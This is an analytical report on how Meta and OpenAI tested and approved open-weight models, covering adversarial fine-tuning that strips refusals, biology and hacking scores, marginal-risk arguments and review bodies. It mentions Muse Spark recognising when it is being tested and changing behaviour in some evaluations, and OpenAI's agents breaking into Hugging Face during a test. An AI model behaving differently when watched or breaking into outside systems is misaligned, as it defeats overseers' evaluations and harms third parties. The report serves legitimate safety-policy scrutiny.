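These rules date from April. In October Meta cited a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework" in its launch posts for Muse Spark Open and Muse Wonder, the latter titled *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026). Meta didn't explain in either post whether anything but the name had changed, so some of the April commitments may no longer apply.

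### What Meta tested before it published Muse Spark Open

Meta reported far more about the closed Muse Spark than it had about Llama 4. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, Meta rated the model high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, because it could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to an attack. The model performed well above human experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Meta rated the risk remaining after safeguards moderate or lower, and gave the same rating to hacking and loss of human control.

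Several of those safeguards work only on a hosted model. Meta trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but also relied on systems that detect persistent misuse and monitor suspicious users over time. On a test of requests related to biological weapons, Muse Spark refused 98% of the time, compared with 75.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Meta measured this on the deployed product with all protections running, so the figure doesn't show how often a downloaded copy would refuse. Meta assumed users would not have the weights, so its assessment did "not include malicious fine-tuning scenarios." It also postponed a full assessment of whether the model could help well-resourced groups develop new kinds of biological weapon, saying future deployments would trigger one.

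So in April, Meta lacked the evidence its own rules required for an open release. Six months later, it published the weights of what appears to be a later version of the same model. In the release post, Meta says it evaluated Muse Spark Open for the most severe risks, found that it met the thresholds for release, and gave it additional safety training because its weights would be public. Meta claims "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" but names no individual test or score there, and refers readers to the model card for detailed results.

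The post does not mention adversarial fine-tuning, which Meta should have carried out if the April commitments still held. It does recommend a tool for people who want to train the model further. Meta also does not say who approved the release. Under the April rules it would have been Wang, possibly with the director of alignment and risk, as it was for the closed Muse Spark. In its report on Muse Spark, Meta named the holders of those two posts as the key decision-makers on the model's risk level and described consultation with the legal, policy, risk and compliance teams.

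Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October without the fuller evaluation report, so people could download the model before they could read the full case for releasing it. Meta promised the report "soon", as it had for Muse Wonder three days earlier. The April framework only requires Meta to publish such reports "in a timely manner", so a short delay would not break the rule. The report on the closed Muse Spark is dated twenty days after that model's launch. But Meta cannot withdraw open weights, so a late report can no longer affect the decision to release them.

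Above all, the report needs to explain how a model from this family could meet the threshold when it isn't running on Meta's servers. The extra training may have made refusals much harder to remove than usual. Meta may also have found that the version it published was less dangerous than the one it tested in April.

Meta could also have argued from marginal risk. In April Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open-weight models on practical steps towards a chemical or biological attack. Muse Spark scored 66.7 on the chemical tasks, and the best of the three scored 53.3. That same model scored 56.3 on the biological tasks to Muse Spark's 50.0, and both scored 92.0 on carrying out an operation. By these measures the marginal risk of publishing Muse Spark might have been modest. Meta does not make this argument in its release post, and probably could not have relied on it alone under the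 April framework.

### The delay and the outside experts

On 15 September 2026 Zuckerberg wrote on X that Meta had postponed the launch of Muse by several months for further safety testing and security reviews. He was probably referring to the personal assistant of that name, which runs on Muse Spark and had launched a week earlier, although ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) described Muse as an AI model. Clubic reported that Meta launched the assistant despite flaws found during testing. Zuckerberg's and Clubic's accounts could both be true, since Meta could have spent months fixing problems and still launched with some left.

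The delay is weak evidence about open weights, because it concerned a service that Meta hosts and can correct. If Zuckerberg's account is accurate, the delay does show that Meta will sometimes give up months in a competitive market for testing. But he was also making an argument. AI executives were debating that month whether the industry should slow down, and Zuckerberg cited the delay as an example of how each company already has the responsibility and the incentive to set a safe pace for itself.

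In the same post he said that Meta Superintelligence Labs was working with independent experts and critics from various fields who reviewed its work. He didn't say who they are, what access they have, or whether any of them could delay a release. The clearest documented example is Apollo Research, which tested Muse Spark before Meta published its April report. Apollo found that the model recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model it had examined, which is a problem for a company that relies on tests. Meta followed up and found that this awareness had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which covered dangerous abilities or was decisive for the launch. Meta therefore published at least one outside reviewer's unwelcome finding, but that doesn't show whether outsiders had any say in publishing weights.

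### Separating safety from business

The order of events supports the business explanation. In December 2025, insiders described a plan for a closed model that Meta could sell, four months before Meta published its finding that Muse Spark was high risk without safeguards. Meta tests models during training, so some staff may have seen worrying results by December. But talk of abandoning open release began in July 2025, when the model under discussion was Behemoth, which had performed poorly.

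The safety explanation is better documented. Meta put its high-risk rating in writing, and publishing the weights would have removed most of the protections it relied on. Even a company with no commercial interest in secrecy should have hesitated to release those weights in April. The same goes for Muse Wonder. Meta could not rule out high chemical and biological risk for that model without safeguards either, according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026), and some of its protections are filters that run on Meta's systems.

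Yet this rating can't fully explain why Meta closed one model and opened another, because the original Muse Spark had the same rating and a later version is now available to download. Between April and October, Meta gave that version more safety training, competitors published stronger open models, and Meta gained a better model to sell. Any of these changes could have persuaded Meta to open it. Meta might well have opened Muse Spark at about the same time whether it was guided by risk or revenue, because as models age, they tend to lose commercial value and similar abilities tend to become available elsewhere.

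Muse Spark 1.3 could provide better evidence of why Meta keeps its strongest models closed. If Meta tested it after adversarial fine-tuning and published a poor result, Meta would have a safety reason to keep the weights closed, regardless of what customers would pay for the model. If the model passed and Meta still kept it closed, the commercial explanation would look considerably stronger.

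## What tests did OpenAI run before releasing gpt-oss?

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, it put the model through adversarial fine-tuning, a step that Meta does not mention for Muse Spark Open. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, and published its test methods and results the same day. It concentrated its tests for severe harm on the larger model, which has about 117 billion parameters but fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, so even a small organisation can run it.

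### The two questions

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). The relevant threshold is "High", which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company first tested gpt-oss-120b in its ordinary form, and the model fell short of High in all three areas. OpenAI then asked two more questions:

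1. Could an attacker fine-tune gpt-oss-120b until it reached High in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity?
2. Would releasing it significantly advance what open models could already do in biology?

OpenAI answered no to both. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that fine-tuning had not brought the model to High.

The question about attackers concerns how dangerous the model is in itself. The question about existing open models concerns marginal risk, and OpenAI says it added this question because it planned to publish the weights. OpenAI asked it only about biology, where gpt-oss was strongest. In cybersecurity, OpenAI relied on the model's weak capabilities. It did no adversarial fine-tuning for self-improvement, reasoning that the model was far from High capability and that a little more training would hardly change that.

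In the OpenAI study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain why they gave marginal risk, the risk a release would add, more weight than in the company's earlier launches. Their reason is that OpenAI can do little once the weights are out. This inference is slightly odd, since an irreversible release is also a reason to look harder at how dangerous the model is in absolute terms, though they accept that both marginal and absolute risk matter.

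### How OpenAI constructed a worst case

Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues object that these refusal rates are of little use for judging a copy that somebody has retrained. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training equipment and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and who could collect specialist data but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

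They then acted as such an attacker might, training away the model's refusals until it declined almost no unsafe requests, with little or no loss of general ability. Next, they trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another to be as capable as possible at hacking, using the training methods OpenAI applies to its own reasoning models. They published only a general description of this work and kept the altered models inside the company.

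The researchers compared the results with o3, a leading OpenAI model that the company offered only as a hosted service and had judged to be below High. In the biology tests they used a version of o3 without refusals. They also compared the results with three of the strongest open models of the time, all Chinese: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. They did not fine-tune these three models and mostly tested them without a browser, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get out of them. That would make gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, which is an error on the cautious side because OpenAI hoped to show that its release added little.

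### The results

OpenAI used four main biology tests. Tacit Knowledge consists of multiple-choice questions about know-how that is hard to find in print. Gryphon Free Response requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. In ProtocolQA, the model is given a published laboratory procedure containing a mistake and must say how to fix it. TroubleshootingBench is similar, but uses 52 procedures that scientists wrote up from their own work and that are not available online.

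Wallace and colleagues present the scores as a chart. The numbers below come from a machine-written summary, Papernotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, and match the researchers' own description except on one point.

| Test (% score) | Human experts | gpt-oss-120b before fine-tuning | gpt-oss-120b after fine-tuning | o3 | Best rival open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
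| Tacit Knowledge | 80 | 68.0 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) |
| Gryphon Free Response | about 20 | 0.0 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 (Qwen 3 Thinking) |
| ProtocolQA | 54 | 26.5 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 (R1-0528) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4 | 23.0 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 (R1-0528) |

The 80% expert score on Tacit Knowledge is the score of the experts' most common answers, while the 36.4% expert score on TroubleshootingBench is one that only the top fifth of individual experts beat.

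The largest gain was on Gryphon Free Response, mostly because the ordinary model refused to answer and scored zero. Removing the refusals alone raised the score to 62.5, and the browser and extra biology training added nine points. On the two tests about faulty procedures, all three changes together added less than three points, and the model still scored well below the experts.

Wallace and colleagues write that the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on the Tacit Knowledge test, but the tabulated scores put o3 about one point ahead, and OpenAI's model card also ranks o3 first. A one-point gap in either direction is within the noise. On the tests involving faulty procedures, o3 led clearly, by 11 points on ProtocolQA and 6.5 on TroubleshootingBench.

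SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests on viruses, pathogens, molecular biology and rare specialist knowledge. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than R1-0528 with a browser. SecureBio also did a wider assessment, which included attempts by its staff to get dangerous help from the model, and rated gpt-oss below o3 in reliability and depth.

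OpenAI ran two kinds of hacking tests. The first used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI measured how likely a model was to solve each challenge at least once in 12 attempts. On the professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3, and its gain over the ordinary version was within the margin of error. The second test used five simulated computer networks in which the model had to plan and carry out a whole attack. No model succeeded on any of them unaided. OpenAI writes in the model card that hints did not help either, while Wallace and colleagues imply that hints helped somewhat.

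### From the scores to the release

Wallace and colleagues say that these results "contributed to our decision to release the model", and that they did not aim to settle its overall level of risk. OpenAI has not published the rest of the reasoning as an argument, but it seems to need these premises:

1. An attacker could not raise the abilities of gpt-oss-120b much further than OpenAI did.
2. The tests measure abilities that would really help somebody cause severe harm.
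3. o3 is below High, so a model that does no better than o3 on these tests is below High too.
4. The fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b does no better than o3.
5. Open models that do about as well are already available, so releasing gpt-oss-120b adds little risk.
6. A model that is below High and adds little risk is acceptable to publish.

The claim that gpt-oss did no better than o3 is well supported, although the two performed about equally on SecureBio's tests. The claim about what is acceptable is a value judgement that tests can't settle. The other claims depend on disputable evidence.

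OpenAI's tests may indicate the limit of what most attackers could do with the model, because OpenAI had expert data, its own training methods and staff who knew the model, advantages that few attackers would have. The researchers tried several other ways to improve the hacking version, and none added more than four points. In biology, letting many copies of the model vote on an answer did not help.

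Wallace and colleagues considered whether an attacker might gain by teaching gpt-oss the biology that OpenAI had held back. During training, OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology sources. It had not halved that text for its o4-mini model, yet the two models did about equally well in biology with refusals removed. Wallace and colleagues take this as a sign that restoring the text would not bring quick gains. It also suggests that the halving did little to make gpt-oss safer.

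The researchers say they may have fallen short of the maximum because their training data was small and had gaps, their software tools were basic, and they did not try extensive retraining on the filtered material. METR (2025), one of the outside reviewers, notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the result.

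Attackers also have more time, so they can apply training methods and software developed after OpenAI published the weights in 2025. This matters most in hacking, where many of the model's failures had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, misused tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon, and better software around the model might correct some of that. More attempts would also help. The researchers estimated that the model would reach 75% on the professional set with 367 attempts per challenge. An attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system would struggle to make that many attempts, but someone searching published code for flaws could.

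OpenAI's result is therefore a fair estimate of what a well-funded team could have done with gpt-oss in the summer of 2025, but it is much less informative about what people will eventually do with it.

Most of the biology tests use harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and all of them are text-based. Making a biological weapon also takes manual laboratory skill, which is hard to write down and harder to test in a quiz, so a high score may overstate the danger. But a test of what the model knows can also miss how much it helps someone who keeps asking it questions for weeks. Meta had compared how people performed with and without Llama 3, while OpenAI's published tests for gpt-oss measured only the model.

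A low score is more informative than a high one. If a model cannot repair a faulty procedure, it is probably a poor guide for a beginner whose experiment has failed. Every model that answered Gryphon Free Response scored more than three times as high as the experts, so high scores there offered no reassurance. OpenAI's answer in biology therefore depended mainly on the two tests about faulty procedures. METR pressed for further checks on ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not outscored the experts. An earlier version of ProtocolQA turned out to have overestimated the models, and OpenAI ran them all again on a corrected one. One outside reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because it was an imperfect picture of real laboratory problems. OpenAI kept it, saying that removing it would leave a major gap.

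OpenAI's o3 is a practical reference because OpenAI had already examined it closely and decided that it was below High. But o3 was close to that threshold in biology. On TroubleshootingBench, it missed the expert mark by about four points, or roughly two of the 52 questions. Less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had also launched ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High in biology. A model that matches o3 is therefore close to High, so the safety margin for gpt-oss is how far it trails o3 at troubleshooting faulty procedures.

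Nobody outside OpenAI can check where it sets the threshold for High. When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI replied only that it weighs test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. It later added that it had fixed internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them, the reasons for them or the procedure. Readers therefore have to trust that o3 is below High, and OpenAI's answer about attackers in biology depends on that claim. The problem is smaller for hacking, because o3 could not complete any simulated attack on its own and was clearly far from the threshold.

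A level of ability that OpenAI could tolerate in a hosted model such as o3 may also be less tolerable in published weights.

### A comparison point that keeps rising

The evidence that similar open models already existed was mixed. A rival open model roughly matched or beat the fine-tuned gpt-oss on two of the four biology tests. The fine-tuned gpt-oss led by about four points on ProtocolQA and by seven on TroubleshootingBench. Wallace and colleagues call the seven-point lead statistically significant. They conclude, reasonably, that the release might add a small amount of new ability in biology without advancing the frontier much.

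Whether gpt-oss significantly raised the state of the art depended partly on when OpenAI made the comparison. At first OpenAI compared it mainly with R1-0528, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking when they came out partway through the review. On Tacit Knowledge, the fine-tuned gpt-oss led R1-0528 by seven points but Kimi K2 by only one. Although gpt-oss had not become any safer, OpenAI explains in the model card that it no longer raised the state of the art significantly because the two newer models had advanced so far.

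Small increases from successive releases add up, so open models can pass a dangerous level without any developer reviewing the total increase. Suppose a model scoring 60 on a hypothetical 100-point test would give novices serious help with a weapon, and the best open model scores 40. Four developers release models in turn, each approving its own if the worst-case score is no more than six points above the best open model already available. The fourth model could then score 64.

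| Release | Best open model beforehand | New model's worst-case score | Step the reviewers see | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 45 | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| C | 50 | 56 | 6 | 16 |
| D | 56 | 61 | 5 | 21 |

All four releases pass. All four developers would have refused to go from 40 to 61 at once, but none of them ever had to consider it. Measurement error makes the problem worse. Wallace and colleagues report margins several points wide on some of their tests, and with margins that wide, each of these steps could be mistaken for no change.

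gpt-oss became part of the baseline too. Before August 2025 the best open model that OpenAI tried on TroubleshootingBench scored 18.4, and afterwards a developer could point to the 23.0 that gpt-oss scored without any alteration. DeepSeek's release policy of December 2026 relies on a similar comparison.

OpenAI's best reply is that it never relied on the comparison alone. It first asked whether the model could reach High, a threshold that does not change when a rival publishes a better model. In the example, a developer with a fixed limit of 60 would have stopped release D, however small the increase. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of open releases could push the frontier to High without any clear jump, so developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk. For models below the limit, OpenAI could add that a company is responsible for the difference its release makes,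 and that withholding a model achieves little when equally able ones are already available to download.

This is a good reply if the limit is firm and every developer has one. OpenAI has not published its limit, which is partly a matter of judgement, and the developer of release D might have a higher limit or none. Release C is only four points short of 60, so with a noisy test its reviewers could not be sure whether it was over the limit. The argument that refusing achieves little also weakens when every developer uses it, because each then cites the others' releases to justify its own.

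Developers could partly fix this with little effort by reporting the comparison twice, once with the best current open model and once with a model from a fixed earlier date, so that readers see the total increase alongside the latest one. Following METR's advice about thresholds would also help. METR would prefer developers to publish defined thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next. As a compromise, developers could update the thresholds regularly, provided they share each update before running the tests that use it.

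### What later work has found

Other developers, including Thinking Machines, have since adopted adversarial fine-tuning, and Meta's April 2026 rules require it before an open release. Thinking Machines compared Inkling with the open models already available, which by then included gpt-oss.

Research since the release has cast more doubt on the tests than on the fine-tuning. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker said that models had outperformed human experts on many biology tests, that many of the tests were more or less saturated, and that what the models could really do remained very uncertain. Once most models score near the top of a test, a developer can no longer use it to show that a new model falls short.

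Scale AI has described a more direct approach, a study that measured how well people performed with AI models. Some novices could use several leading models from 2025, including o3, while others had only the internet. They worked on ten tasks, from troubleshooting virus experiments to analysing pathogens, and the longest took up to 13 hours. The novices with the models did significantly better on nearly all the tasks.

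The finding matters for gpt-oss because OpenAI used o3 as its safe reference. OpenAI defines High in biology by how much a model helps novices, and it had placed o3 below that level. The study shows that novices can get a lot out of models about as capable as o3, which OpenAI's tests for gpt-oss were not designed to detect. It doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about o3, because participants could combine answers from several models, and o3's contribution is unknown. They also worked only on computers, so the study didn't test whether novices could carry the advantage over into a laboratory.

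In cybersecurity, the reference point soon became obsolete. Wallace and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below High in hacking. By December, OpenAI was warning that its coming models would probably reach that level, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Hacking ability had already increased significantly in its recent releases, partly because the models could work for longer on their own. A developer that wants to repeat OpenAI's argument in this field can't assume that any model weaker than the latest hosted one is below High. It has to keep comparing against an old model such as o3 or measure directly against a written threshold.

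## Who reviewed and approved gpt-oss?

If OpenAI followed its own rules, its chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designated gave final approval to gpt-oss, but OpenAI has not said which. It has published a conclusion by the Safety Advisory Group, its main internal review body, and a summary of the advice from outside experts that it accepted and rejected. One of those experts has published its own account. OpenAI's record does not cover the final decision, though Meta has published no comparable record for any Llama model.

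### The approval chain in August 2025

OpenAI created the Safety Advisory Group in December 2023, in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI policies. The version that applied to gpt-oss dates from April 2025. Under that version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group consists of company leaders from different departments. The chief executive, or a person he designates, appoints members for one-year terms, can reappoint them, and picks the chair. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so the group can reach a conclusion without a vote.

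The group works mainly from reports that OpenAI's staff prepare. Before a launch, staff run automated tests on any model with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't already cover. They are supposed to get as much out of the model as an attacker could, and OpenAI's example for models whose weights will be public is fine-tuning. OpenAI wrote this example into its rules almost four months before it released gpt-oss. Staff put the test results into a Capabilities Report. The group can then find that the model has reached a threshold and recommend safeguards, find that it hasn't and recommend no further action, or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or tests by outsiders.

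If a model reaches High, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could happen, the protections against each, how well they work, and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or say that the safeguards are inadequate and propose different conditions. OpenAI says the group will try to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

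For an open-weight model, the release decision depends almost entirely on whether the model is found to reach High. OpenAI's protections against malicious users rely on refusals, monitoring, or limiting access to trusted people, and none of these is dependable once the weights are public. A High finding would therefore probably have stopped OpenAI from releasing gpt-oss, although OpenAI does not state this as a rule.

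Rival models also have little influence on the finding, because OpenAI judges High in biology by comparing a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021. If another developer releases a model at High or above without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards. It must first confirm the release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI didn't need this exception for gpt-oss because the group placed the model below High.

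The Safety Advisory Group sends all its recommendations to OpenAI Leadership, which makes the final decision on whether to deploy and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

The board of directors is the only body above the chief executive in this chain, and it works through its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024. That same month, it disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked to keep AI systems to their intended objectives, and the team's two leaders left. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the committee's first task was to spend 90 days evaluating and developing OpenAI's safety practices, then make recommendations to the board. Altman, one of the first members, left the committee in September 2024, when OpenAI turned it into an independent oversight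 committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

Under the 2025 framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports from the leadership, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The board can still reverse the release of a hosted model after launch, but it can only reverse a decision to publish weights before they are released. OpenAI does not say in the framework that the committee must see a decision before the company acts on it, so the safeguard works for open weights only if the directors hear about a release beforehand.

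### What OpenAI disclosed about the decision

In the model card, OpenAI reports one conclusion by the Safety Advisory Group, that adversarial fine-tuning had not brought gpt-oss-120b to High capability. OpenAI uses "we found" for its comparison with rival open models and doesn't mention the group, so it is unclear whether the group examined that comparison.

OpenAI also doesn't say that the group recommended publication. Under the framework, a finding that a model is below High leads only to a recommendation of no further action. Somebody else had to decide to publish the weights, and OpenAI does not name that person in the card or describe how they weighed the benefits against the risks.

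OpenAI also doesn't name the group's members or chair, or say when it met, whether anyone dissented, or whether the chair had to settle a disagreement. The card doesn't mention the Safety and Security Committee. It ends with an alphabetical list of about 120 contributors, including Altman, without saying what any of them did.

OpenAI should have a better record internally, because the framework commits it to documenting the reports the group receives and the group's decision and reasoning. Any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information. The public gets only the scope of the tests, the results in each area, and the reasoning behind the decision to deploy. The card describes the tests and results in detail, but gives the reasoning only as answers to the two questions about fine-tuning and rival models.

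### The postponements of June and July 2025

The clearest public evidence of Altman's part in the decision is that he announced each schedule change himself. At the end of March 2025, he wrote on X that OpenAI would publish an open-weight language model in the coming months. He said the company would evaluate it under the Preparedness Framework like any other model and would do extra work because people would modify it after release.

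People expected the model in June. On 10 June Altman postponed it until later in the summer for reasons of quality rather than safety, saying that the research team had done something unexpected and impressive that needed more time. OpenAI then planned to release the model in the week of 14 July, but on 11 July Altman postponed it again without a new date, saying that OpenAI needed to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas. He added that the company could not take the weights back once they were out, and that this was new for OpenAI. Aidan Clark, who led the work on the model, wrote that its abilities were phenomenal but that the team wanted more time to be proud of it in every respect. His broader explanation may mean that safety wasn't the only reason for the second delay. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August.

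Altman's explanation fits the published record. The outside reviewers' advice led OpenAI to add training data, create a new test and rerun old ones, which took time. OpenAI had asked reviewers to suggest only changes it could make within 14 business days, and 17 business days passed between Altman's second announcement and the release. But neither OpenAI nor the reviewers have said when the review took place, so the similar timing may be a coincidence.

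The delay also helped OpenAI's case on marginal risk, because the two rival models it added to its comparison came out during it. Moonshot AI published Kimi K2 on 11 July, the day of the second postponement, and Alibaba published Qwen 3 Thinking two weeks later. Nothing suggests OpenAI delayed the release for this reason.

### What the outside reviewers could see and change

OpenAI named three external reviewers of its fine-tuning method: METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who studies how well AI systems can hack. They received an early draft of the research paper and unpublished details about the training data, methods and software OpenAI used in its tests. They also had a one-hour question-and-answer session with the researchers. SecureBio also tested the altered gpt-oss.

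According to METR, the early draft contained preliminary results for o4-mini, one of OpenAI's hosted models, and the test transcripts METR received were also from o4-mini. OpenAI ran the fine-tuning experiments on gpt-oss-120b after considering the reviewers' advice. This order was sensible because the reviewers could still change the tests, which is more than most outside reviewers are offered. However, METR mostly judged a plan. It assessed how OpenAI had followed its advice by reading the published paper, when the weights were already public.

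OpenAI also decided what the reviewers could comment on. A recommendation was in scope if it improved OpenAI's attempts to draw out dangerous abilities or added tests, was relevant to catastrophic risk, needed only data that OpenAI could obtain, and fit the 14-day limit. An earlier version of the guidelines had also included safeguards, but the later version dropped them from the scope. METR did not assess the model's abilities as a whole or "evaluate the merits of releasing its weights," so METR's name on the card, at least, does not imply an endorsement of the release.

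METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. The recommendations went to OpenAI's researchers and the Safety Advisory Group. This is the best evidence that any outside opinion reached the people advising Altman. Nobody has published what the group thought of them.

OpenAI says it received 22 recommendations from the three reviewers and acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent. It trained the model on more data about faulty laboratory procedures, updated an old virology test, checked that its training settings were the best available, and reported refusals separately from failures. It also added a test on unpublished laboratory procedures, apparently TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI's case in biology rested mainly on that test and one other, so the reviewers had considerable influence on the evidence.

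OpenAI explained why it declined the other three urgent recommendations.

| What a reviewer recommended | Why OpenAI declined |
|---|---|
| Let the model make several attempts and keep the best one, in all tests | OpenAI had done this in some tests and expected little more from repeating the rest |
| Drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, because it captures real laboratory problems imperfectly | The test provided a unique safety signal, and wider changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release |
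| Measure what closed and open models could do in combination when the closed model refuses | Closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions, so the result would say little about real malicious tasks |

OpenAI's last refusal is the most questionable. A sensible criminal would use the strongest hosted model for every step that looks innocent and a downloaded model only for the steps the hosted one refuses. OpenAI said it didn't measure this because its test questions were too harmless to show the effect. That is a good reason to distrust such a measurement, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. To answer the recommendation properly, OpenAI would have needed different questions, which it might not have been able to write and test in 14 business days.

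The card describes only these three refusals, but OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations, so it must have set aside eight others that were less urgent. By METR's count, OpenAI implemented five of METR's seven recommendations about drawing out the model's abilities, but only two of its six proposals for additional tests. METR puts the total at eight of 17, while it reads OpenAI's card as claiming nine. The difference is probably METR's request for clear criteria for High, which METR counts as only partly addressed because OpenAI has kept those thresholds private.

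OpenAI's and METR's totals are not quite consistent. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made five. But OpenAI counts 12 urgent recommendations and METR made only six of those, which would leave six from the other reviewers. OpenAI may have merged overlapping recommendations, but it hasn't published the full list, so readers can't check.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's review and approval before publishing its statement. METR says that it did not change its conclusions, but that it made one material edit at OpenAI's request. It removed a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI considers the content of drafts confidential. The passage concerned the criteria for High, the point on which METR was least satisfied. Readers therefore know that the two versions differed in a way METR thought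 relevant to the criteria, but they don't know what the difference was. METR was right to disclose the deletion, since outsiders would not otherwise have known to ask about it.

### The shortcut for gpt-oss-safeguard

On 29 October 2025 OpenAI published two more open-weight models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which sort text according to rules the user supplies. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) names four outside organisations that took part in early testing: SafetyKit, Tomoro, Discord, and ROOST, which works on open safety tools. They looked at how well the models applied rules and what developers needed, so this was product testing, not an external review of severe risks.

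OpenAI did not repeat its worst-case tests for the gpt-oss-safeguard models. According to its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), these are fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss whose training included no additional biological or cybersecurity data, so OpenAI determined that its earlier worst-case estimates also applied to them. It did check how the models behaved as ordinary chatbots, a use it advises against but can't prevent.

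The framework supports this shortcut. In a footnote, OpenAI says that a model fine-tuned from one that was below High will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its abilities have increased significantly. The shortcut is also reasonable because OpenAI had tried in August to measure how capable anyone could make gpt-oss by retraining it, and training it to sort forum posts is unlikely to make it more capable than that.

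The argument depends on the August estimate staying accurate. OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because methods keep improving, and says it will reassess its tests as needed. Less than three months had passed by October, so relying on the old result was probably safe. The argument would be much weaker for a version released two years later, but the footnote sets no time limit. In the report's account of this determination, OpenAI doesn't say whether the Safety Advisory Group made it or was consulted.

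### The review process in 2026

OpenAI's arrangements have changed since then, mostly because of its hosted and internal models. When it published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI also notes there that the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on how much computing power went into a model, so a small open-weight model could fall outside the legal rules and still need a review under OpenAI's own.

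In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. In August OpenAI said it was looking to evolve the Preparedness Framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. That month OpenAI was also reported to have dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and divided its duties among other groups. The source is OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a news article, so the details need caution. The summary does not report that the Safety Advisory Group, a separate body, has gone. But the group's work depends on the quality of the reports it receives, and if the summary is right, different people now have to prepare them.

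OpenAI described its current process in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post published on 18 November 2026. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. During internal use, it tests how they behave and monitors them closely. When it offers them outside the company, it tries to prevent misuse and unintended behaviour on a large scale. The post also covers how OpenAI responds to incidents and discloses them.

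OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the rules on who reviews and approves a release. Unless OpenAI has changed them since April 2025, the chief executive makes the final decision, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees it but does not have to approve it in advance.

Publishing weights would presumably count as external deployment. OpenAI's summary of the post lists alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring as its main protections. At publication, OpenAI would control only alignment, which means training the model to behave as intended, and a user could undo it afterwards. A reviewer of an open-weight model would have to use the August 2025 approach and show that the model was not dangerous enough to need the other protections.

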